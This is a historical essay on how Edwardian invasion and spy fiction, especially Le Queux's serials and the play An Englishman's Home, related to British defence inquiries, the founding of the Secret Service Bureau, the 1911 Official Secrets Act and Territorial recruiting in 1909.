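According to a famous anecdote, Harmsworth rejected the first invasion route because it passed through villages where hardly anyone bought the *Mail*, and had the Germans march through towns instead. Clarke told this story and Morrison repeats it as fact. Melby traces it to a 1951 memoir by Bernard Falk, who did not explain how he had heard it. Le Queux does not mention the change in his autobiography, and in the book edition he said that the plan followed the published opinions of leading strategists. He was unlikely to admit to such a change, so his silence proves little. The advertisements show that Harmsworth knew the commercial value of naming towns, but not that he overruled a field marshal to include more of them.

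Many accounts, including the history blog Airminded, say the book sold more than a million copies, but that figure is also uncertain. Melby found the claim in a book that Le Queux published in 1915 to expose German spies, when it suited him to show how widely people had read his warnings. *The International Circulation and Impact of Invasion Fiction* (2020) finds that the novel sold about as well as other bestsellers, but far fewer copies than Marie Corelli's *The Sorrows of Satan*, a proven bestseller of 1895.

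Morrison reports that the serial added 80,000 to the *Mail*'s circulation and argues that a significant part of the electorate must have seen some of it. That is probably right, but most of the people who saw it were already buying the *Mail*, which sold more than a million copies a day before the serial began.

### How readers took it

*The International Circulation and Impact of Invasion Fiction* presents the novel as more influential than its sales suggest. The novel drew censure in parliament, extensive newspaper coverage and much satire, and it divided its readers. The best-remembered parody of the genre is P. G. Wodehouse's *The Swoop!* (1909), in which nine armies invade England at once.

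Melby doubts that the stories' popularity is a sign of fear. He argues that they suited the new mass newspapers because they made readers part of the event. The marketing supports him. A reader in Essex could look up whether the Germans would reach his town the next day, and Elwin Thomas clearly enjoyed his fictional death for Portsmouth. The same person might follow the serial for fun and still come away alarmed that the army was too small, so we can't tell from sales or circulation how many people Le Queux frightened.

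Publicity could also mix the fiction with the campaign. In May 1906 a New Zealand newspaper held in Papers Past advertised the serial with words that Roberts had supposedly spoken about "this remarkable novel" in the House of Lords. The passage that followed was an appeal to the public to take up the question of the army.

### Seventy thousand men

Ministers thought they had settled the invasion question a year before the serial appeared. Balfour's Conservative government had taken it to the Committee of Imperial Defence in 1903. Gray (2018), in *David G. Morgan-Owen. The Fear of Invasion*, links the decisions of those years to the army's poor performance in South Africa and the possibility of a Russian attack on India. Ministers had to know how many men the army needed at home before they could decide what it was for.

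Balfour later explained the committee's method to the Commons (Hansard). The committee asked its military experts for the smallest force with which an enemy might attempt an invasion, even as a "forlorn hope", to push Britain into a humiliating peace. They answered 70,000 men. A small expedition is harder for a fleet to catch than a large one, so if the navy could stop 70,000 men, it could stop any serious invasion. The committee concluded that even 70,000 could not land. In March 1905, Balfour told MPs that an invasion large enough to "inflict a fatal blow or threaten our independence" was "impossible" (Hansard, 1905).

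Roberts was Commander-in-Chief during much of this inquiry. Melby (2017), reviewing David Morgan-Owen's book *The Fear of Invasion*, notes that Roberts then thought the force for home defence "in excess of our requirements". If Morrison is right about the endorsement of 1894, Roberts wanted compulsory service well before he came to fear invasion. He may have been sincere about the German danger by 1906, but it also gave him a better argument for compulsory service.

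Much of the quarrel after 1905 was over numbers, which the two sides used to mean different things.

| Number of men | What it referred to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000–10,000 | The largest force that might get past the navy | Admiralty, before the second inquiry |
| 70,000 | The smallest force with which an enemy would attempt invasion | The committee's military experts, 1903–04 |
| 120,000–150,000 | The invasion that Roberts feared | Roberts's case to the second inquiry |
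| 200,000 | The soldiers that ships always available in German ports could carry | Roberts, November 1908 |

The Admiralty confirmed the first figure in a written answer in Hansard (1908). Roberts gave the last figure in a speech to the Lords, reported by cable in Papers Past. It measured shipping in harbour, which does not show that an army could be landed in Norfolk.

### Who obtained the inquiry of 1907?

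In February 1907 Lord Lovat, an ally of Roberts, asked in the Lords whether a foreign invasion must "necessarily be confined to a raid of 10,000 men" (Hansard, 1907). Roberts described an enemy landing on the east coast, between the Regulars, who were mostly in the south, and the Volunteers in the manufacturing towns of the north. The Spectator (1907) found the picture "painfully interesting" and wanted a stronger second line of defence behind the navy.

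Roberts then approached Balfour privately. He argued that changes in Europe had made the 1905 conclusions out of date, and asked Balfour to defend or withdraw them. Balfour replied that as leader of the opposition he had neither the staff to investigate nor the authority to change the committee's findings, and that Roberts should appeal to the committee. He forwarded the appeal to Campbell-Bannerman, who recognised its importance and in November 1907 appointed a sub-committee under Herbert Asquith, then Chancellor of the Exchequer.

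Asquith and Balfour both gave this account in the Commons in July 1909. They led opposing parties and had each dealt with part of the matter, so their agreement is good evidence. The account also fits the archives. The Committee of Imperial Defence's *Invasion*, signed on 20 July 1907, shows that the subject had returned to the committee months before the sub-committee met.

The inquiry did come "in the wake of" press campaigns by the *Daily Mail* and others, as Morrison writes, but sixteen months passed between the serial's last instalment and the sub-committee's appointment. The Prime Minister who appointed it had been content to leave the serial to the public's good taste. Neither Asquith nor Balfour mentioned Le Queux, though they may have preferred not to. A 1914 newspaper article, *Invasion of Britain* (Papers Past), said that the agitation of the "Invasion School" had "compelled" the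 inquiry, but that school included Roberts and Lovat as well as the novelists. Roberts, a field marshal with a seat in the Lords, could get a reply from the leader of the opposition without the serial's help. His private lobbying obtained the inquiry, though the serial may have made it a little harder for ministers to refuse him.

### What the committee decided

The sub-committee sat for almost a year. It heard Roberts and Colonel Charles Repington, the military correspondent of *The Times*, and questioned naval and military experts about German mobilisation, shipping, and the time needed to embark and land. Asquith said that it had assumed the worst case, in which most of the Regulars were abroad and the attack came without warning. The Committee of Imperial Defence's *Report of a Sub-Committee* (1908) is dated 22 October.

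Asquith, by then Prime Minister, announced the conclusions to the Commons on 29 July 1909. He said that an invasion on the scale Roberts feared was "absolutely impracticable" while the navy was supreme. If Britain permanently lost command of the sea, no army, even one like Germany's, could save it. Harcourt had said much the same to the officers who attacked him in 1872.

The committee still wanted an army at home, to defeat small raids and to force a serious invader to come in large numbers. Without one, a few thousand men might slip past the fleet and do great damage. The minutes of the Committee of Imperial Defence quote the formal conclusion that "for purposes of calculation" the invading force should be taken as 70,000 men, to give "an ample margin of safety". If the home army could beat 70,000, an enemy would have to bring more, in so many transports that the fleet could hardly miss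 them.

The War Office now had to be able to beat 70,000 invaders after the expeditionary force, the Regular troops meant for war overseas, had left the country. Asquith told MPs that he did not know how anyone had arrived at this figure, and that it would "do as well as another". Balfour, who had used the number in 1905 to show that invasion was impossible, had to explain its origin to him. Balfour accepted this new use of the figure. He thought that a landing by 70,000 men had been out of the question in 1903 and 1904, but was now "just on the margin" of possibility. Asquith did not believe that so many would ever get through.

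The second inquiry set a higher standard for home defence than the first, and Roberts deserves some credit for that. But both inquiries judged a successful landing very unlikely, so a peer quoted in Hansard (1910) overstated the change when he called the new position "diametrically opposed" to Balfour's earlier one.

Asquith also said that the naval and military members had been unanimous, but the committee's minutes from the spring of 1911 suggest otherwise. When the War Office wanted to circulate a memorandum based on the 70,000 figure, the First Lord of the Admiralty objected that his department had always considered the assumption false, and suggested reconsidering the whole question. Asquith conceded that the conclusions did not represent "the precise views of any particular department" but refused to reopen them.

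The 70,000-man standard was a compromise, and each service had money at stake in it, because a larger assumed invasion force strengthened the case for spending on soldiers rather than ships.

### No conscription

In November 1908, before Asquith's announcement, Roberts moved in the Lords that Britain needed an army strong enough to make the most formidable foreign nation hesitate to land, and that the government should publish its conclusions. The Lords passed the motion, to some surprise abroad, according to Papers Past's *Imperial Defence*. Richard Haldane, the Secretary of State for War, answered in a speech at Cambridge. The Gisborne Times' *Defence of Britain* (1908) reported him as saying that soldiers and sailors had studied the transport of 150,000 invaders and thought it impossible. He also complained that Roberts was proposing a rival army scheme before the country had tried the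 present one.

Haldane had created the Territorial Force, a part-time volunteer army, that year to guard the country so that the Regulars could go abroad. The 70,000 standard gave him an official reason to have it, so the inquiry that Roberts had obtained helped his main opponent defend a voluntary system.

The National Service League grew quickly under Roberts, and in July 1909 he brought a bill for compulsory training before the Lords, who rejected it by 123 votes to 103. The Spectator's *Universal Military Training* (1909) called the result a triumph for the bill's supporters, because the leaders of both parties had opposed it. The magazine backed the League, but its claim was reasonable, since 103 peers had defied their leaders. Even so, a bill that could not pass the Conservative-dominated Lords had no chance in a Commons with a large Liberal majority. Asquith made his statement about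 two weeks later and Balfour agreed with it, which left Roberts without a leading ally in either party.

The League tried to make its proposal sound mild. In 1912 The Spectator's *Lord Roberts on Home Defence* said the League wanted "emphatically not conscription in the Continental sense". Its model was the Swiss army, a trained citizen force for defence at home. Limiting the force to home defence answered the objection that British conscripts would end up in colonial wars, but it tied the case for compulsion to the risk of invasion, which two official inquiries had by then judged either impossible or barely possible.

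In the debate of July 1909, the Conservative MP Arthur Lee pointed out a weakness in Haldane's plan. Haldane admitted that the Territorials would need six months' full-time training before they could meet continental troops on equal terms. Lee imagined a rising in India, like that of 1857, that drew most of the Regulars away. A competent enemy, Lee argued, would attack at once, before the Territorials were ready. Haldane replied that the Territorials would mobilise on the same day as the Regulars, that it would take a long time to ship 168,000 men to India, and that any prudent government would keep some Regulars back in the meantime. This was a reasonable answer, but it meant that fear of invasion could still keep Regulars at home, even though the Territorials existed to release them.

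Lee did not want conscription either. He preferred to spend the money on the navy and the Regulars. So did the Liberal Charles Dilke, who objected to keeping 400,000 men for a "most improbable bare possibility". Many in parliament accepted that home defence was inadequate, but they drew different conclusions, and Roberts could not count on their votes.

### Where official fear came from

The historian Niall Ferguson has described British fears of invasion as "completely divorced from strategic reality". Morgan-Owen disagrees in *Invasion* (Oxford University Press). He accepts that neither Germany nor France made any serious plan to invade Britain between 1900 and 1914. But British strategists did not know that, and in his view the navy steadily lost confidence that it could prevent a landing.

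One reason was that, without radar or effective aircraft, British ships might not notice a German force leaving port and crossing the North Sea. In November 1907, the month the second inquiry began, Admiral Fisher told a London audience to "sleep quiet in your beds". According to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1909), he blamed "all sorts of Leagues" for reviving the bogey of invasion. Morgan-Owen shows that Fisher was secretly overseeing a risky plan to use the newest warships, including HMS *Dreadnought*, to forestall a German landing. Gary Sheffield, reviewing the book for the Western Front Association (2018), reports Morgan-Owen's charge that Fisher was irresponsible because he knowingly played down to ministers the danger of German raids.

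The army's plans added to the navy's worries. The General Staff hoped to send all six Regular divisions to France if Germany attacked, and to leave home defence to the Territorials. Winston Churchill, who became First Lord in 1911, compared the Territorials to "a mass of cotton wool instead of a quarter-inch plate". Distrust of the troops ashore made the Admiralty feel more obliged to stop even a small landing. By 1914 an officer in its planning section was complaining that defending the east coast had forced the fleet to run risks.

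Ferguson and Morgan-Owen are partly answering different questions. Ferguson is right if "strategic reality" means what Germany intended, but British planners had to act on what they thought Germany could do. Gray is convinced by Morgan-Owen's argument that historians found no invasion plans in the German archives and wrongly assumed that British officials had not taken the risk seriously. Morgan-Owen's larger claim, that the problem of invasion affected almost every other part of British war planning, is harder to reconcile with the Admiralty's objection in 1911 that 70,000 was too many. Part of the explanation is that the navy worried more about raids than about a full invasion. Its statements in committee were also arguments against giving money to the army, so they may not reliably show what its planners believed.

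On paper, the third inquiry owed even less to popular alarm. The minutes of the Committee of Imperial Defence (1913), printed that January, show that Asquith proposed it himself because foreign navies, submarines, flying and wireless telegraphy had changed since 1908. Naval manoeuvres may also have contributed, since *The Spectator* had reported in 1912 that an attacking fleet used fog to land a considerable force before anyone discovered it. Minutes of the Committee of Imperial Defence (1913) printed in March show that Churchill understood that nobody meant to challenge the general conclusions of 1908, and that he considered the new facts "comparatively minor modifications". The sub-committee finished its report, the Committee of Imperial Defence's *Attack on the British Isles from Oversea* (1914), on 15 April. Hansard (1914) shows that MPs were still asking to see it on 27 July, eight days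 before Britain entered the war. According to Morgan-Owen, the government had still not decided whether to send all six divisions to France.

None of the reasons officers and ministers gave in these inquiries came from a novel. Where the fiction and the official papers resemble each other, it is often because Roberts contributed to both. He helped to plan the invasion in Le Queux's novel, then presented his own to the sub-committee. The War Office's small German intelligence section may be an exception. The Riddle of the Sands' *Essays & Journal Articles* summarises Hiley's finding that the section's officers convinced themselves, on flimsy evidence, that Germany was planning an invasion, although naval obstacles made one unfeasible. Le Queux's later spy stories are relevant here, but even in this case Hiley argues that the officers' delusion fed the public's fear.

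Morgan-Owen says little about the public. Melby points out that the fear in Morgan-Owen's title is that of admirals, generals and politicians, not the average reader of the *Daily Mail*. That leaves open the possibility that ministers who did not believe in an invasion had to allow for voters who did. Haldane gives the best evidence for this. In a 1909 letter to Balfour, which Morrison quotes, he wrote that Roberts's repeated warnings were "doing a good deal of mischief". He said the rumours of German plots that reached the War Office were almost always ridiculous but showed a "dangerous state of nervousness" about sending the expeditionary force overseas. When the Admiralty asked in 1911 to revisit the 70,000 figure, Haldane opposed it partly because changing the policy would "revive unrest".

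Public alarm therefore helped to protect a standard of home defence that the Admiralty thought too high. Haldane did not say who had caused the alarm, though in the letter he blamed Roberts, who had been making speeches about invasion for years. Le Queux probably contributed to the alarm, but the policy Haldane was protecting relied on volunteers.

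## Spy novels and the founding of the British secret service, 1909

In Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910* (1906), German agents wreck the railways before the army lands. In 1909 he published *Spies of the Kaiser*, a novel about such agents. That year a committee of ministers and officials decided that Britain needed a secret service, after hearing evidence that came partly from Le Queux. Other invasion writers had at most befriended a general or annoyed a prime minister, so this looks like the most direct influence any of them had on a government decision.

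### The novel and the reward

In Le Queux's *Spies of the Kaiser*, two amateur spy-hunters take on a network of 5,000 Germans. The spies, who work as waiters, barbers and servants, map the country district by district, try to steal military inventions, and prepare to blow up the Forth Bridge. The *Weekly News*, a penny paper that sold well in the industrial north, began the serial on 13 March 1909 (Hiley 1985, *The Failure of British Counter-Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914*). Two weeks earlier the paper had appointed a "spy editor" and offered £10 for information about foreign spies (Laurie-Fletcher 2014, *On Their Majesties’ Secret Service*). In his introduction, Le Queux complained that the war minister had returned his file of evidence "without comment".

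People had been reporting such spies for years. In 1900 a letter to a London newspaper warned that French cyclists were touring the parts of Kent and Sussex best suited to a landing. By 1908 the reports were about German cyclists. That July Mark Lockwood, the Conservative MP for Epping, asked Haldane, the Secretary of State for War, about foreign officers sketching and photographing the countryside around Epping. Haldane replied that no law prevented it, except near fortifications, and agreed with another MP that the government's own survey maps showed everything better. In November Lord Roberts told the House of Lords that there were 80,000 Germans in the country, "almost all of them trained soldiers", but the 1911 census found 53,324 German-born people, including women and children.

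### Edmonds's list

Colonel James Edmonds ran the War Office section that looked for foreign spies. He had a staff of two and £200 a year, according to *Early secret agents* (Knightley, 1993). His list of cases reported to the War Office included five from 1907, forty-seven from 1908, and twenty-four from the first three months of 1909.

Laurie-Fletcher connects this rise with the spy novels, newspaper reports and questions in parliament from the same years. This is plausible for early 1909, when the monthly rate doubled while the *Weekly News* was offering its reward. The jump from five cases in 1907 to forty-seven in 1908 is weaker evidence for the connection, because Edmonds took full charge of the section only in January 1908, and an officer who starts collecting reports will find more of them. *Spies of the Kaiser* cannot have prompted any of those fifty-two cases, though *The Invasion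 of 1910* or the newspapers might have prompted some.

Knightley says that Le Queux gave Edmonds a list of fictional cases he had prepared for the novel, which would mean the secret service owed its existence to a hoax. Hiley's notes suggest the list was more mixed. One entry came only from an article in the *Morning Post*, and another came from the mayor of Canterbury, whose credibility the police doubted. A third concerned Franz Losel, a photographer at the naval port of Sheerness, whom Scotland Yard had investigated in 1904 and who had faced a spying charge in court in 1905.

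Le Queux passed letters and witness reports to his friend Edmonds. He appears in the committee's papers as the "famous author". According to Laurie-Fletcher, Edmonds recognised that some of this material came from Le Queux's imagination but believed that it was "based upon serious facts". Edmonds's other main informant was Fred Jane, a naval writer and novelist known for practical jokes.

Edmonds had reasons other than novels to suspect waiters and barbers. During the war of 1870, Germany was believed to have placed agents in France who worked as waiters, barbers and language teachers, and one of his sources was the memoirs of a former French agent. The novelists probably took the idea from the same war. The seventy-six reports are weak evidence of a spy network, because many of the people who sent them had probably read the same newspapers and serials and would have told similar stories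 about Germans with cameras whether or not any of the Germans were spies.

### The committee hears the evidence

Asquith's government gave a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence its instructions on 25 March 1909, during an alarm over German battleship building and twelve days after the first episode of *Spies of the Kaiser* appeared. Haldane chaired the subcommittee. The other members included the First Lord of the Admiralty, the Home Secretary, the Postmaster-General, the head of the Metropolitan Police, and Lord Esher, an influential adviser on defence. Sir Charles Hardinge represented the Foreign Office. General Spencer Ewart, the army's Director of Military Operations, and Admiral Bethell, the Director of Naval Intelligence, were also members.

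They had to consider how dangerous foreign spying in Britain was and whether to change the way the Admiralty and War Office obtained information from abroad. Popular accounts tend to leave out the second question.

Edmonds testified first, on 30 March. In his unpublished memoirs he recalled that Haldane had advised him to stress the danger that spies would carry out demolitions. On 17 March Haldane had attended an army exercise at Hastings in which imagined German spies had blown up the railway bridges and tunnels, so troops had to go by car to meet the invader.

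Esher asked Edmonds, apparently as a joke, whether he was worried about the large number of German waiters. He wrote in his journal that Edmonds was "a silly witness" and that spy-catchers "get espionage on the brain". But the committee reported in July that the evidence had left no doubt that "an extensive system of German espionage exists in this country".

Haldane's change of mind is hard to explain. Edmonds credited the mayor of Canterbury's report, but that dates from May 1908, and in July Haldane was still brushing Lockwood aside. Hiley thinks the change cannot be dated accurately. Laurie-Fletcher suggests that the number of reports impressed Haldane, that his admiration for German efficiency led him to expect efficient spying, and that he saw a chance to show radical Liberals why Britain needed a strong army. The last reason is conjecture. If the number of reports did sway him, the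 fiction had some influence, since it had probably prompted some of them. Haldane could discount most of the reports, as he had discounted Lockwood's, and still think that so many could not all be wrong.

Shortly before the committee's final meeting on 12 July, the War Office obtained what looked like a detailed German plan for invading England, supposedly from a commercial traveller. Laurie-Fletcher says that a group of German-Americans had forged it and sold copies to believers, including Le Queux and Robert Baden-Powell, the founder of the Boy Scouts. He also says that Ewart and another general talked Haldane out of his doubts. But the minutes Hiley cites show that at the meeting Haldane was still inclined to think the plan was a fake, perhaps made by the French. The forgery came too late to inspire the secret service, which had been proposed more than two months earlier.

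### A bureau for spying abroad

The proposal came from Ewart. At the second meeting, on 20 April, he asked whether the government could set up "a small secret service bureau", and a smaller group under Hardinge went away to work out the details. Its report of 28 April was so secret that only one copy existed. Keith Jeffery, the official historian of MI6, regards its proposals as in effect the founding charter of modern British intelligence. As Jeffery recounts in *MI6*, the new bureau was to have three tasks:

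1. to stand between the Admiralty and War Office and any foreign spies who offered to sell them information;
2. to send agents around Britain and work with the county police to find out what foreign spies were doing;
3. to act as the link with a permanent agent abroad, probably in Brussels, through whom other British agents would send their reports.

Only the second had anything to do with the spies in Le Queux's novel. The other two came from problems the Admiralty and War Office had described to the committee. They said their means of finding out about German ports and dockyards were "defective", and that they had to deal directly with foreigners selling secrets, which was risky and embarrassing.

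These complaints were older than the novel. In 1903 the War Office hired William Melville, the former head of the Metropolitan Police's Special Branch, mainly to investigate German spying, and he sent his assistant to Germany on missions disguised as business trips. In 1907 War Office officials consoled themselves that every foreign government believed Britain already had an efficient secret service in Europe. By January 1908, as Hiley has shown, naval intelligence was looking for paid agents.

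Readers of spy novels also believed that Britain already had a capable secret service, and Le Queux was partly responsible. In his *Secrets of the Foreign Office* (1903), a British agent outwits the French foreign minister with a drugged cigar. Andrew's *The Origins of the Secret Service Bureau* shows that the army and navy in fact had only small, poor intelligence departments that could collect very few secrets. Le Queux's stories therefore gave the public a reason to demand the arrest of German waiters, but not to think that Britain needed more spies.

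The National Archives says that the government set up the Secret Service Bureau to address the public's fear of invasion and spies. That fear explains the inquiry better than it explains the creation of the Bureau. A new law or a few arrests might have calmed the public, but an office that officials refused to acknowledge could not. An internal summary gave a different reason, which was that using the Bureau as a go-between would make it "impossible to obtain direct evidence" that the government had dealt with spies.

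The full Committee of Imperial Defence approved the plan on 24 July, at a cost of a little over £2,000 a year. The Bureau opened in October with two officers, Captain Vernon Kell from the army and Commander Mansfield Cumming from the navy. Cumming spent his first full day at the office and "saw no one, nor was there anything to do there". Disputes over which department controlled what caused part of the delay. Bethell had led Cumming to expect that he would run the whole service, then told him in September that he and Kell would be equals. They soon divided the work between counter-espionage at home under Kell, which became MI5, and intelligence abroad under Cumming, which became MI6.

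### The Official Secrets Act of 1911

Le Queux had also complained that British law left spies free to do as they liked. He was right, but the War Office had noticed the problem first. The Official Secrets Act of 1889 required officials to consult the Attorney General before an arrest and did not allow them to search a suspect's house. In April 1907 a conference of naval and military officials recommended strengthening the law immediately and asked the War Office to look into police surveillance of foreigners. Hiley traces both ideas to an emergency powers bill that army intelligence officers had wanted since the invasion scare of 1888. The Liberal government would not accept the whole bill, so the conference hoped to get it through as "small and independent measures".

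The case of Lieutenant Siegfried Helm showed how weak the law was. In 1910 the army caught Helm, a German officer, sketching the defences of Portsmouth. He had drawn them through a public telescope on the seafront, and his notebook also recorded the exact distance between his bed and his chest of drawers. The War Office persuaded the government's lawyers to use the 1889 Act, but the local magistrates gave him bail against all advice, and he went free in November.

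The new Act passed the Commons on Friday, 18 August 1911, during the Agadir crisis, with 117 MPs present. It made it easier for police to arrest and search. It also let a court infer a hostile purpose from a defendant's circumstances, conduct or known character, so the prosecution no longer had to prove a particular act of spying. Alpheus Morton, a Liberal, said the bill "upsets Magna Charta" and then voted for it. A handful of radicals and Labour members voted against.

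Years of spy stories may help explain why so few MPs objected to the Act, though Laurie-Fletcher also gives more immediate reasons. A German, Max Schultz, was awaiting trial for trying to buy naval information at Plymouth, and the government was in a hurry. The Act's content owed much more to the officials of 1907 than to the stories.

### The spies Kell found

Kell eventually found German spies, though few of them resembled Le Queux's. They worked for Gustav Steinhauer, a former Berlin policeman who had trained as a private detective in Chicago and ran the British section of German naval intelligence. Steinhauer recruited mainly by writing to Germans who lived in Britain. Most were not interested. Many had settled into British life, and some had left Germany to escape its politics or its army. His agents included Karl Gustav Ernst, who collected and passed on the other agents' letters and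 was a barber, like some of Le Queux's fictional spies, and George Parrott, a British naval warrant officer.

| | In *Spies of the Kaiser* | In Kell's investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5,000 agents | a small group |
| Purpose | to prepare an invasion | to gather information for the German navy |
| Method | mapping, theft of inventions, demolition | letters and paid informants |

Kell caught German agents by reading their post. As Home Secretary in 1910 and 1911, Winston Churchill replaced warrants for individual letters, each of which he had to sign, with general warrants covering all of a suspect's correspondence. By 1914 the index held 1,189 entries. In *The establishment of the Secret Service Bureau*, Andrew calls the real network a significant threat because of the naval race, but accepts that most of the "spies" who had persuaded the government in 1909 were imaginary. Hiley's *Spying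 for the Kaiser* also treats the public's obsession as having some basis. Richards (2018), by contrast, calls the espionage threat a fallacy in *Popular emotions and the spy peril, 1914-1915*. These accounts disagree less than it seems, because Germany did have agents in Britain, but Haldane's committee had blamed the German General Staff, had no good evidence about the naval agents, and feared sabotage by a network that did not exist.

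The novelists' picture of spying survived inside the Bureau. Armgaard Karl Graves, a swindler turned German spy, went to prison in 1912 and told Kell that Germany had divided Britain into twenty-four districts. In each, he said, servants, governesses and head waiters reported to an officer every month. He also said that part of his own mission was to sabotage the Forth Bridge. Kell believed him, although the districts and the bridge both appear in *Spies of the Kaiser*. After an early release, Graves went to Berlin at Kell's expense to fetch a book listing every German agent in Britain. He wired for more money, received it, and never produced the book. Laurie-Fletcher takes this as proof that fact and fiction were influencing each other. Graves may have borrowed from Le Queux, or he may simply have guessed what a British officer wanted to hear.

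Historians still argue about how well Kell did. On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain entered the war, the Home Secretary told the Commons that the police had arrested twenty-one spies or suspected spies. In *World War I*, Andrew writes that MI5 and the police rounded up every German naval agent "of any significance", and quotes Steinhauer's recollection that the Kaiser raged for almost two hours at the news. The Riddle of the Sands' *Bibliography* lists two articles in which Hiley contests the story of the great round-up. The second replies to Andrew's authorised history of MI5.

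Steinhauer's recollection is only weak confirmation from the German side. Hiley points out that an Australian journalist, Sidney Felstead, compiled Steinhauer's memoirs in 1929 and 1930. Felstead had already described the spies' defeat in *German Spies at Bay* (1920), which was based on British official sources, so the British and German versions passed through the same writer. Andrew's wording is also difficult to disprove, since anyone the police missed can be called insignificant. The dispute matters little for the comparison with Le Queux, because even if all twenty-one suspects were spies, his fictional network was more than two hundred times as large.

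### The Bureau without the novels

Historians generally accept that the spy scare contributed to the Bureau's foundation, but they disagree about how much the novels mattered. David French, in a 1978 article on spy fever, treats the public alarm and the government's measures as one story in which the novelists had a part. Andrew blames the evidence of 1909 on "media and popular imaginations", a phrase that covers newspapers and rumour as well as books. Laurie-Fletcher, who has studied the fiction most closely, says only that the rumours and beliefs it repeated "seemingly" affected policy. Hiley begins with the officials' conference of April 1907 and credits the War Office with the initiative. Gordon (2022), in *Vox clamantis in deserto?*, attributes the growth of British intelligence between 1870 and 1914 to the habits of government departments, the army leadership's indifference, and intelligence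 officers' growing part in making policy. Novels are not among his three main causes, but he is mostly concerned with the army's foreign intelligence, where they were least likely to matter.

The spy scare probably affected the two halves of the Bureau differently. The navy and War Office had recognised the need for Cumming's half by 1908, and that need would have grown with the German fleet. Even without the scare, some kind of foreign service would very likely have followed within a few years. The scare may have brought it forward, because it put Ewart on a committee with the people who could approve and pay for agents in Germany.

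Kell's half, the counter-espionage office, is more doubtful. Melville was already investigating suspects, and officials wanted stricter laws but had made little progress with a Liberal government. The committee's belief in an extensive spy system depended heavily on Edmonds's list, which depended on reports from the public. Without those reports, Edmonds would have had only the lessons of 1870, a few serious suspects such as Losel, and his own conviction, which had failed to impress Esher. The government might then not have created the office until a case like Helm's arose.

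Even on this account, the novels deserve only part of the credit. Newspapers, Lord Roberts and the naval race also encouraged people to look for spies, and neither Edmonds's list nor the committee's report shows how many of the letter-writers had read Le Queux.

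## An Englishman's Home and the dreadnought panic of 1909

*An Englishman's Home*, a play about an invasion, opened in London's West End two months before Edmonds gave his evidence about German spies, and men were soon enlisting between the acts. Meanwhile, the Cabinet was arguing in private over how many battleships to build against Germany, a dispute that became public in March and ended with an order for eight. Recruits and ships can both be counted, so we can ask how many of either a popular story could have produced.

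### A family in the suburbs

*An Englishman's Home* opened at Wyndham's Theatre on 27 January 1909 and ran until June. Its author, billed only as "A Patriot", was Guy du Maurier, a serving major in the Royal Fusiliers. His brother Gerald, a well-known actor, produced the play.

As Bulfin recounts in *Foreshadowing the War*, the Browns are busy with their hobbies when soldiers from "Nearland" occupy their house. The censor had insisted on an invented name for Germany. A football supporter called Geoffrey Smith protests that he is only a looker-on, and dies trying to get a better view of the fighting. Brown's daughter cannot nurse the wounded because she has never learned how. The Volunteers who come to help are willing but hopelessly disorganised. Brown finally takes up arms himself, and the enemy commander has him executed because civilians have no right to fight under the laws of war.

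Du Maurier wanted the play to end bleakly. His producers added British regulars about to rescue the house, and the mixture made many people laugh. Some apparently took the play for satire. A writer in *The Times*, quoted in The Colonist's *An Englishman's Home* (1909), found it crude and rather amateurish but thought it significant that anyone had staged such a play at all.

The play blamed private citizens for failing to train, and men who felt accused could enlist before it ended. Captain A. H. Trapman, adjutant of the London Cyclist Battalion, attended the first performance and bought the advertising space in the programme. According to Ridout's article *An Englishman's Home*, on a regimental history website, recruiting sergeants had free access to the theatre and signed men up in the intervals. The battalion announced within a week that it was at full strength, the first Territorial unit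 to get there, and the London Scottish followed twenty minutes later. The twenty-minute detail sounds like regimental legend, but Bulfin also records recruiting at the theatre, from a booth in the foyer.

The play had influential supporters. Lord Esher, who would soon sit on Haldane's spy committee, chaired the association that raised Territorials in the County of London. He saw the first performance and hoped that theatre companies would take the play to the large towns. In early February a cable in the Taranaki Daily News (1909) reported that statesmen were using it to rouse the country. F. W. Hirst, who counted the dreadnought alarm as one of six panics, complained of a ban on parodies of the play. If there was a ban, it did not stop all the mockery, since Bulfin lists music-hall skits and Wodehouse's *The Swoop!*.

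Esher used *An Englishman's Home* to recruit part-time soldiers. The play was an odd choice, because du Maurier had written it in support of compulsory service and it shows part-time soldiers as hopelessly disorganised.

### Counting the recruits

On 4 March Haldane gave the Commons unusually exact figures for what he called "a great boom" in the Territorial Force, then less than a year old. He said in Hansard that its strength had grown by about 30,000 between 1 January and 25 February. Since 3,853 men had left in that time, nearly 34,000 must have joined. Recruiting was rarely that fast. Hansard (1912) puts the intake for the nine months to June 1911 at 35,362.

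| Date | Officers and men | The play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1909 | 207,600 | Not yet open |
| 25 February 1909 | 237,600 | Fifth week |
| July 1909 | 270,200 | Run over |
| 1 October 1909 | 270,100 | |
| 1 July 1912 | 270,400 | |
| 1 July 1913 | 250,100 | |

London had been far behind the rest of the country, but in those eight weeks it rose from 54 to 80 per cent of its establishment (the number of men it was supposed to have). The country as a whole rose from about 66 to 76 per cent.

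Bulfin connects the 30,000 recruits with the recruiting drive that Esher launched to capitalise on the play. But the count starts on 1 January, and nearly half the period it covers had passed before the play opened. Haldane gave no weekly totals, so the number who joined before then is unknown.

Other inducements arrived at about the same time. Esher appealed through the *Daily Mail* for the 11,000 men London still needed. A cable in the Gisborne Times' *The Territorial Army* (1909) attributed the response jointly to newspaper comment, the play and Esher's appeal. An anonymous donor gave £10,000, over 200 large firms offered Territorials three weeks' holiday, and a thousand Londoners enrolled in three days. The holiday probably mattered a good deal, because Territorials had to go to camp each summer and a clerk might otherwise have lost his only break. By 8 March an MP was asking the government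 to treat its civil servants as well as London employers treated their staff, according to Hansard. When Haldane thanked those who had helped, he named the *Daily Mail*, other newspapers and the employers, but not the play.

Where the recruits joined is evidence both for and against the play's influence. The Ashburton Guardian's *The British Army* (1909), a cable of 25 February, put London's recruits at 11,000. If that covers the same weeks as Haldane's figures, about two-thirds of the new men joined elsewhere, where few people can have seen the play so soon, though they could have read about it. Recruiting improved much faster in London, as one would expect if the play and the appeal had worked, but both were aimed at London, so the totals can't separate their effects.

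The recruiting rush lasted about six months. After February the net gain fell from nearly 4,000 men a week to under 2,000, and by October there were 311 fewer men than in July, according to Hansard (1909). These net figures understate recruiting because many men were also leaving. An official estimate in Hansard (1909) was that 37,000 of the 108,000 men serving on one-year engagements in October 1908 had since left. War Office rules also held the total down. In July, 127 units were full and 80 were below three-quarters of their strength, but Haldane refused to let the full units take extra men, according to Hansard (1909).

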